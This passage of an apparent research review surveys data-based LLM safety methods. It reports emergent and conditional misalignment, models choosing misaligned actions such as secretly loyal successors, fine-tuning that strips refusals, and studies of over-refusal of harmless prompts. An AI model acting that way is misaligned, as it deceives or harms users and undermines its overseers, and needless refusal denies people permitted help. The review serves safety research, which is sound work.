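- Tagging inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful text, so that the model learned to expect the marker near such text. A generation method called SafeBeam uses these predictions: at each step it discards the half of the possible continuations that are most likely to lead to the marker.

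All the models then went through instruction tuning that included safety examples, and then looked about equally safe. Clear differences appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them again on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 43.8% |
| Filtered, plus rephrased text | 33.6% |
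| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering alone raised the rate by 5 points, so it contributed nothing to the overall fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. The researchers did not compare the filter with random deletion, so part of that rise may come from having less varied data. The three kinds of added text lowered the rate by 23.8 points, and tags with SafeBeam lowered it by another 11.6. That last step is partly a change in how the model generates text, which anyone with the weights can switch off. But the tags had to be in the pretraining data. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%.

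Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless questions. However, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later tested the released model, SafeLM, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* and found that it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice as many as their own models. When they replaced SafeLM's post-training with their own, these refusals fell to 17.3%, but attacks on the model succeeded more often. Some of SafeLM's apparent safety may therefore come from refusing too much.

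### Does a model need bad text to recognize it?

Maini and colleagues think filtering failed because a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. This objection predates their study. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered toxic text out of two large public collections and trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. Their strictest filter on one collection, the Pile, removed about 40% of the data. The resulting model generated text that was 31% less toxic on average across three tests, but it was 2.7% less accurate at identifying toxic text.

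Toxicity filtering weakened the model's ability to recognize toxicity, but it reduced the model's own toxicity far more. Filtering the other collection, C4, for toxicity also made models worse at answering ordinary questions, though Longpre and colleagues note that having less training data could explain this. They did not test whether filtering made the models harder to turn into safe assistants.

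Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did test this. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. More 4chan text generally made the untreated model more toxic, but up to a point it also made the toxicity easier to remove. The best share was around 10%. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one test:

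| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering changes the model's internal activations as it writes, pushing them away from a direction associated with toxicity. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

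Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where each v is the direction of a concept, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model, a concept's entanglement fell as its share of the training data grew. If toxic text is rare, then, pushing against toxicity may also disturb unrelated concepts. The larger models fit this account. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower toxicity than strong steering of the clean model, and it did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text (a loss of 2.65 compared with 2.88).

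The benefit was much smaller with supervised fine-tuning, at less than 2 points. It was also uncertain against deliberate attacks. When the researchers searched for text strings that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a gap that could be due to chance.

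The objection has two good replies. First, it may not apply to filtering out whole subjects, since Rathi and Radford found it easier to train a model to refuse health questions after removing medical text. A model can recognize an unfamiliar subject by its vocabulary, but toxic and harmless remarks often use the same words. Second, a model can learn about harmful material from text that criticizes it. In *Safety Pretraining*, training on rephrased text led to a lower attack success rate than training on the original text or leaving it out.

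However, training a model on criticism of harmful text may not be enough if it isn't also trained on the text itself. Minder and colleagues inserted short comments into about 10% of their pretraining documents. Each comment judged the preceding text against a written set of values, called a constitution. In one small-scale experiment, they kept the comments but gave the harmful documents a weight of 0. The model followed the constitution about as well as one trained without any comments.

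### Unsafe answers from safe facts

A filter can also fail because the model infers the deleted material from what remains. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The study treated a statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. It treated the reverse, naming drug B when asked how to cause heart failure, as unsafe.

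Researchers deleted all the unsafe reversed statements from the training data, trained a small model on the rest, and then taught it to refuse harmful questions. The model still gave 30.6% of the harmful answers when an attacker supplied the first word, and 43.2% after further fine-tuning on harmless data. When the researchers rewrote the unsafe statements as warnings instead of deleting them, these rates were higher, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

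Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every short segment of text and teaches the model to stop writing after an "unsafe" verdict. In the artificial world, this method cut the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on safe questions. The experiment shows that such inferences can defeat a filter, but because its facts are simple and easy to reverse, it gives little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary text.

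### Text about AI

Text can affect a model's behavior without being toxic. Web pages, novels and research papers contain many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to play an AI assistant might imitate those systems. This idea is known as self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens.

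One model's data had passed through a keyword filter that removed almost all discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. Two others had unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before and after SFT and DPO, the second time with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless:

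| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, plus documents about aligned AI | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Filtering lowered the misalignment rate by 13.8 points before post-training, but by only 5.8 points after it. Including documents about aligned AI lowered the rate by 35.5 points before post-training and 24.2 points after it. When the data included those documents, filtering made a difference of just 2 points.

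Tice and colleagues do not expect to recommend filtering out text about AI. They consider the benefit too small to justify the effort and the loss of useful training data, and filtering would leave the model with less information about the risks of AI. The model trained on filtered data also scored higher on antisocial traits in a personality test. Its answers were close to random, which suggests that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

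The large effect of the added documents should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers wrote the documents to match the test questions, although the effect was just as strong on a second set of questions that had no matching documents. Stories about kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well. Random answers would score 50%, so the unfiltered model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than chance. Ai2's OLMo 2 model, which was trained on none of these documents, scored 7.7% on the same questions after its own post-training. Ordinary training can evidently produce an equally good score.

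The documents about misaligned AI made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it was better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behavior more easily when the model has seen many examples of it, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity. But when Tice and colleagues added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the model remained worse after post-training, at about 42%.

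### When to add safety text

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when pretraining first included the rephrased text, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. The models trained on 600 billion tokens in total. The additions began at the start of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until the additions began, the models trained only on safe text.

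With ordinary text generation, the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning, were those that first saw the additions after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After mathematics fine-tuning, the 20% start was safest. With SafeBeam, introducing the additions from the beginning was best in all three cases, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tags meant. The model that never saw the additions was the least safe before instruction tuning, which is further evidence against relying on filtering alone. It answered only 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model that saw the additions from the start.

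Models that were given safety text earlier in training also received more of it in total, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because the models with the most safety text were not always the safest.

Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. With no system prompt, the late-addition model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for the other. Adding the documents only during midtraining gave 24.2%, so the effect did not depend on timing in any simple way.

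Minder and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they kept the quantity of added text the same. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and placed the same comments either throughout pretraining or only at the end. The timing mattered for values but hardly for refusals:

- In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model with early comments chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model with late comments. A control model that gave harmful documents a weight of 0 and had no comments did not improve.
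- Against jailbreaks, late comments worked as well as early ones or slightly better.

The advantage in the dilemmas was only about 4 points for smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may underestimate it. The benefit of the early comments also depended on fine-tuning answers that expressed the same values in a similar style. Most of it disappeared when models were fine-tuned on ordinary answers to the same prompts.

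The disagreement with Tice and colleagues may come from the kind of text each group added. Documents about AI systems in situations close to the test questions can probably change a model's answers quickly, while general comments on web pages may take longer to affect choices in unfamiliar situations. Neither group repeated its large training runs with different random seeds, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

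### Whether models drift back

*Safety Pretraining* raised the worry that post-training only covers up what a model learned earlier. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) makes this more precise with a theory called elasticity. It argues that because pretraining uses far more data than alignment, models resist alignment and quickly return toward their pretraining behavior when later fine-tuning opposes the alignment. In its experiments, training a model back toward an earlier stage gave a lower loss than training it forward to the next. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, in the same work, models that received more aligned data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad data.

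If the theory is right, a model with good pretraining dispositions should drift back toward good behavior. The evidence is mixed. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and all of them kept roughly the misalignment rates they had after post-training. But in the first version of the study, from December 2025, about 120 million tokens of similar training returned the unfiltered model to its rate before post-training. The revised study used far more synthetic text and longer fine-tuning, so it is unclear what caused the change.

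Refusals are less durable than values under later fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear protection. The models' values also weakened, but models with early comments still did better on values than those without. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the attack success rate back to about 2% and reversed most of the decline in values. For a developer who controls the fine-tuning, this costs much less than a new pretraining run.

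Users who download a model can skip that precaution. Li, Tang and colleagues also tested safety verdicts in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary web text. They first assumed that the developer could mix a few safety examples into a user's fine-tuning data and make the model begin each answer with a verdict. The attack success rate was then 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without those two measures, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. SafeLM also failed against harmful fine-tuning. Its attack success rate was above 75%, or above 60% with SafeBeam.

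Pretraining models to have good dispositions did not prevent emergent misalignment either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Every model began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, including the one trained on millions of documents about well-behaved AI. No pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others.

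## Adding or choosing safety examples in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, developers usually reweight data by adding more examples of one kind. This shifts the balance as a higher weight on the old examples would, but the new examples also cover more kinds of request, so they can do more.

### A few hundred refusals

In 2023 many open models had learned to follow instructions from data with no safety examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to 20,000 ordinary ones. They paired each harmful instruction with a safe answer written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. They then fine-tuned three models, including LLaMA 7B, for four passes through each mixture.

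Without safety examples, LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the data, made its answers much less harmful and barely changed its scores on standard ability tests. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the data, the model was too cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Models trained to refuse harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions.

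Later experiments found the same trade-off, sometimes more extreme. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned two models only on harmful jailbreak prompts. Its ranges below cover different ways of choosing the training prompts, and the ranges for harmless prompts also cover two test sets.

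| Experiment | Unsafe answers, before and after | Refusals of harmless prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety for Whom?*, 8 billion parameters | 26% → 0.1% | 2% → 74% |
| *Self-Mined Hardness*, 8 billion parameters | 11.5% → 2.1–3.1% | 20–22% → 74–84% |
| *Self-Mined Hardness*, 3 billion parameters | 20.1% → 0.9–1.1% | 14–22% → 90–94% |

Including general data alongside safety examples can reduce false refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers expanded its harmful prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and false refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share reversed most of the increase, although the test had only 34 harmless prompts. But *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that more general data also weakens the safety gain, so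 developers have to find the right proportion for each model and data set.

The content of the safety answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split them into a refusal statement and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Models trained only on the explanations refused fewer harmless prompts for every number of examples tested, from 256 to 2,048.

### Pharmacist and learned weights

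If too many safety examples cause false refusals, a developer might do better by choosing a few good ones. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, learn a weight for each safety example. They assume that a user will later fine-tune the model on data that includes harmful examples, and they look for weights that make its safety training harder to undo. The weights w minimize

f( θ\*(w) − α∇h(θ\*(w)) ), where θ\*(w) minimizes Σ γᵢ(w) gᵢ(θ) and γᵢ(w) = e^(wᵢ) / Σ e^(wⱼ)

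Here gᵢ is the loss on safety example i, and γᵢ is its share of the total weight. Training on the weighted examples gives the parameters θ\*(w). The method then simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, where h is the loss on harmful examples and α is the step size. The function f is the resulting model's loss on a validation set. An exact solution would require a full training run for every set of weights, so Liu and colleagues approximate the training with a single step and leave out a computationally demanding second-order term.

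The developer uses the learned weights only to rank the examples, then keeps the highest-ranked ones, deletes the rest, and trains normally. Deleting examples instead of weighting them during training matters because the effect of weights might fade over the safety training's 20 passes through the data.

Liu and colleagues compared their selection with the full data set, a random selection of the same size, and TaskVary, which picks the safety examples least similar to the user's data. They trained Llama 2 7B on each selection and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 further examples, of which between 0% and 30% were harmful. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers afterward:

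| Safety examples | From BeaverTails | From RepNoise-Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Full set (11,604 or 5,018) | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Random selection (5,000 or 2,500) | 65.1% | 29.5% |
| TaskVary (5,000 or 2,500) | 76.7% | 29.3% |
| Pharmacist (5,000 or 2,500) | 61.6% | 25.9% |

Pharmacist outperformed random selection by about 3.6 points on both data sets and matched the full sets with half the data or less. But switching from BeaverTails to RepNoise-Refusal made a difference of about 36 points, ten times Pharmacist's gain over random selection. Selection took 3.9 hours and saved 1.7 hours per safety training run, so it would save time only if the developer used the selected data at least three times.

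### DataRx and the model's weak points

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if the user's data is harmless. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tried to prevent this by adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. They chose requests that the model handles badly because they expected it to learn little from requests it already refuses.

The method first computes two reference points inside the model: the average representation of 100 refusals, C_r, and of 100 harmful answers, C_c. If h(d) is the model's representation of a request with its answer, the refusal score is

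R(d) = average over layers of [ cos(h(d), C_r) − cos(h(d), C_c) ]

where cos measures how closely two directions agree. Each candidate example then receives the score

Sᵢ = R(request i with the safe answer) − R(request i with the model's own answer)

DataRx values each example by how much higher the safe answer scores than the model's own answer, and keeps the examples with the highest values. If the safe answer to a request scores 0.30 and the model already refuses with an answer that scores 0.28, the example's value is only 0.02. If the model instead complies with an answer that scores −0.20, the value is 0.50.

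Zhang and colleagues tested three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation. Their baselines included random selection and SSS-B, a method from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) that picks refusals at random but takes equal numbers from each category of harm. The table gives the average attack success rate after fine-tuning:

| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
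|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, SSS-B | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, SSS-B | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made every model less safe than adding none, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy data. Comparing DataRx with random selection exaggerates the value of its score, because DataRx considers only harmful requests paired with refusals, while random selection can draw any example in the set. SSS-B is a fairer baseline because it also uses only refusals. For Llama 3 with BeaverTails, DataRx beat random selection by 46 points and SSS-B beat it by 31. With Aegis, DataRx was only 1 to 3 points better than SSS-B.

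The model's own answers were useful for choosing examples. Ranking examples by the safe answer alone and keeping the top 100 gave Llama 3 an attack success rate of 3.4% with Aegis, compared with 0.7% for the full score. In *Self-Mined Hardness*, by contrast, hard and random harmful prompts gave attack success rates within about a percentage point of each other. Those models trained only on harmful prompts, so choosing well probably matters more when safety examples are scarce.

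### How much harmful data causes emergent misalignment

Changing the proportions of training examples can also dilute bad ones the developer missed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad answers. Misalignment on unrelated questions appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. With code, even mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure.

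Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a similar experiment in four domains in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. In the results section, they report noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and none for code. But they warn in the conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10%, and this inconsistency makes the study weak evidence for any threshold.

The kind of harmless data seems to matter more than its share. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 bad answers about code, law, medicine or security. They then added general conversations equal to just 5% of that data, either at random or with a selection method called Interleaving++. This method favors answers that misaligned models find much harder to predict than an aligned model does:

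score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + ε)

The small constant ε prevents extreme scores when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. The method also removes refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. Averaged over the four subjects, the results were:

| Data added | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the training subject |
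|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| 5% random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Adding random conversations accounted for most of the improvement, and selecting them mainly helped with coherence. Each result comes from a single run. The last column shows that the model still gave as many bad answers in the subject it was trained on. Kaczér and colleagues wanted this, because a company that offers fine-tuning may want to let customers teach unusual behavior without changing the whole model. But dilution fails a developer who is trying to remove the bad behavior.

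Dilution does not always prevent broad misalignment either: Rosser and Lee's model became broadly misaligned although half of its training data was ordinary conversation.

### Misalignment that returns in the training context

The low rates after dilution may also depend on which questions researchers ask. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. They then asked the models eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The questions were unrelated to programming, but the requested format resembled the insecure training examples.

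| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in even 10% harmless conversation seemed to remove the misalignment on the standard questions. With the Python format, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely reduced GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remained at 5%. The misaligned answers showed the same broad misbehavior as when the insecure code was undiluted, including harmful advice and extreme views.

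A second experiment used recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, 8.7% of GPT-4o's answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to a user bored on a road trip. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which also gave misaligned answers to some ordinary prompts.

These results fit the earlier analysis of conflicting answers, which found that a weight or a proportion has a lasting effect when examples disagree about the same prompt. Ordinary conversations and coding tasks look so different that the model can learn good behavior for one and bad behavior for the other. Correct answers should therefore work better when they appear in the same context as the bad ones. *Persona Features* offers some support for this. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on either secure code or correct health advice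 nearly eliminated its broad misalignment, but the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterward than the one trained on health advice.

This pattern can also appear without mixing. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on bad medical advice alone, always with an instruction to put the answer between special tags. On general questions, 12% to 23% of their answers were misaligned with that instruction and 0% to 1% without it. Adding harmless medical examples left the 12% to 23% range almost unchanged. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction.

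Finding no misaligned answers to generic questions is therefore weak evidence that dilution has worked. Suppose one user prompt in 200 resembles the bad data and the model misbehaves on 22% of those. The overall rate of misaligned answers is then about 0.11%, and a test of 800 randomly chosen prompts has a 41% chance of finding none. A test made up only of general questions might never find one. A developer can write test prompts that resemble the bad data only if they know it is there and what it looks like.

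Measurements inside the model may help catch problems that the misalignment score misses. In *Persona Features*, an internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Broader tests help too, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with the same score on the eight standard questions can misbehave in different ways.

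Fine-tuning on good examples can still cause problems in specific domains that general tests miss. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on well-behaved examples made all four models tested more misaligned in a related domain.

### After further training

Most of these experiments measured safety as soon as fine-tuning ended. Bianchi and colleagues did no further training, and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after one pass through the mixed data. Their results show that safety examples can protect refusals during fine-tuning, but not how long the protection lasts if training continues without those examples.

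Pharmacist did face later training, with 20 passes through the user's 1,000 examples. Using safety examples from RepNoise-Refusal, the share of unsafe answers depended heavily on how many of the user's examples were harmful:

| Harmful examples among the user's 1,000 | Random selection | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 15.1% |
| 100 | 26.5% | 21.4% |
| 300 | 56.6% | 53.4% |

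Careful selection kept a small advantage throughout, but 300 harmful examples were enough to undo most of the safety training under either method.

Dubiński and colleagues tested the opposite order, training on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. Afterward, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times as often as without it. That is far below the 22.3% they found after mixing the two kinds of data, so later harmless training may remove much of the misalignment that dilution only hides. Ten thousand conversations of a few hundred tokens each amount to a few million tokens, whereas post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion.

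## Removing fine-tuning examples that weaken refusals

Adding safety examples offsets the damage that other fine-tuning data does to a model's refusals. A developer can also try to find and delete the examples that do the damage, but this is difficult because most of them look harmless.

### How ordinary data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took two models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating, before and after a single pass through the data:

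| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as its parameters change, or that learning to be helpful may conflict with learning to refuse. If general forgetting were the only cause, almost any data would do similar damage, so it would hardly matter which examples a developer deleted.

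He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that it matters a great deal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on just 100 examples at a time, for five passes, and tested it on 520 harmful requests:

| 100 training examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random, from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| From Alpaca, with gradients most like those of harmful examples | 66.5% |
| From Alpaca, with internal representations most like those of harmful examples | 71.0% |
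| Openly harmful requests and answers | 65.8% |

The selected Alpaca examples contained no harmful content, yet they weakened refusals about as much as openly harmful ones. Many were lists or calculations. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in randomly chosen examples as lists, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, so the format alone can weaken refusals, and a filter for harmful content would miss it.

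These experiments show that a small selection of examples can greatly weaken a model's refusals when the model is fine-tuned on nothing else. They don't show that deleting the selection from a large data set would protect the model, because the thousands of remaining examples might do the same damage more slowly. The ranking was also less reliable at identifying safe examples. On Dolly, the 100 examples ranked safest by their gradients gave an attack success rate of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random ones, although the results varied widely between runs.

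### Ways of scoring examples

The gradient method starts from a simple approximation. If a model takes one small training step of size η on example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by about

η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

An ordinary example therefore makes a harmful answer more likely if their gradients point in similar directions. He and colleagues take 10 harmful requests and average the gradients twice, once with harmful answers (g_harm) and once with safe ones (g_safe). Each training example then receives the score

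score(z) = g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_safe

The method calculates gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer. It also needs to subtract the similarity to safe answers. Without this step, fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, higher than the 46.6% for the 100 highest-scoring ones.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for each fine-tuning example. The problem has the same two-level form as the one in Pharmacist, except that the weights apply to the user's data instead of the safety examples. The weights w minimize

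Σ ℓ( θ\*(w); safe example j ), where θ\*(w) minimizes Σ σᵢ(w) ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Here σᵢ(w) is the weight on fine-tuning example zᵢ. In practice, SEAL trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted fine-tuning data alone and the other on that data plus safe answers. If an example has a loss of 1.5 in the copy trained without safe answers and 2.0 in the copy trained with them, it probably conflicts with safe behavior, and SEAL lowers its weight.

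A version of SEAL that needs less computation drops the model copy trained without safe answers, assuming that a large model can fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly. If it can, weighting the examples might have no lasting effect. But SEAL, like Pharmacist, uses the weights only to rank examples, and deletes the lowest-ranked ones before the real fine-tuning.

Two other methods look at the model's internal representations, which are much cheaper to compute than gradients. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, introduced LARF. It first scales each layer's parameters up and down by 10% or 20% to find the layer that most affects how often the model refuses. If r is that layer's representation of a training example, the score is

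score = cos(r, r_unsafe) − cos(r, r_safe)

where r_unsafe and r_safe are the average representations of the same harmful requests with harmful answers and with refusals.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, also consider what the model would have answered without the example. They subtract the average representation of 100 refusals from that of 100 harmful answers to the same requests, which gives a compliance direction v. With v scaled to length 1, the score is

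score = [ h(training answer) − h(model's own answer) ] · v

where h is the average representation of an answer's tokens. If the training answer measures 1.4 along v and the model's own answer measures 0.3, the score is 1.1. If the model's own answer already measures 1.3, the score is only 0.1, because the example would teach little new compliance. Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so DataShield uses the representation of the prompt's last token as a substitute. The same research group's DataRx makes a similar comparison in the opposite direction, to find refusals worth adding.

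All these methods keep or delete whole examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that useful and damaging tokens often occur in the same answer. Their method, TOSS, trains one reference model on harmful answers and another on good examples of the task, and scores each token as

score = ln P_harm(token) − ln P_task(token)

If the harmful model gives a token a probability of 60% and the task model gives it 10%, the token's score is ln 6, or about 1.8. TOSS gives the highest-scoring 10% of tokens a weight of 0, as in one version of Rathi and Radford's medical filter.

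The costs differ enormously. Zhang and colleagues measured how long four of the methods took to rank 10,000 Alpaca examples with Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Time | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| LARF | 0.17 hours | 1 |
| DataShield | 0.5 hours | 1 |
| Gradient similarity | 3.5 hours | 1 |
| SEAL | 40 hours | 2 |

### DataShield on Alpaca and Dolly

To test DataShield, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, deleted the 2,000 with the highest scores, and fine-tuned models on the remaining 8,000 for three passes. They did the same with the rival methods. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation:

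| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | Unfiltered | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 50.3% | 47.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 26.8% |

DataShield lowered the attack success rate in every case, by 9.5 to 35 points. But only Llama 3 trained on Alpaca ended close to its original rate, and fine-tuning had weakened its refusals the least. After training on filtered Dolly data, Llama 3 still complied with 60% of the harmful requests, almost five times its original rate.

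The experiment has no baseline in which examples are removed at random, but other results in the paper allow a rough estimate. Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 26.3% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and 61.8% after training on 10,000. If the rate rises in proportion to the amount of data, deleting 2,000 of the 10,000 examples at random would lower it by about 8 points; if it rises with the logarithm, by about 3 points. DataShield's reduction of 29 points is much larger than either estimate.

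The same estimate doesn't work for Llama 3 on Alpaca, because 1,000 random examples gave a higher rate (36.8%) than 10,000 did. Results evidently vary a good deal between runs or samples, so chance may explain part of the 9.5-point improvement.

Some of the published figures also look wrong. The unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly, which the table above omits, match the gradient method's results for Llama 3 on all three test sets. In most settings of a separate experiment, training on the 1,000 examples SEAL rated riskiest gave identical results to training on the 1,000 it rated safest, which is very unlikely if the models trained on different data. DataShield's comparison with SEAL therefore deserves little weight.

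### Comparisons with random deletion

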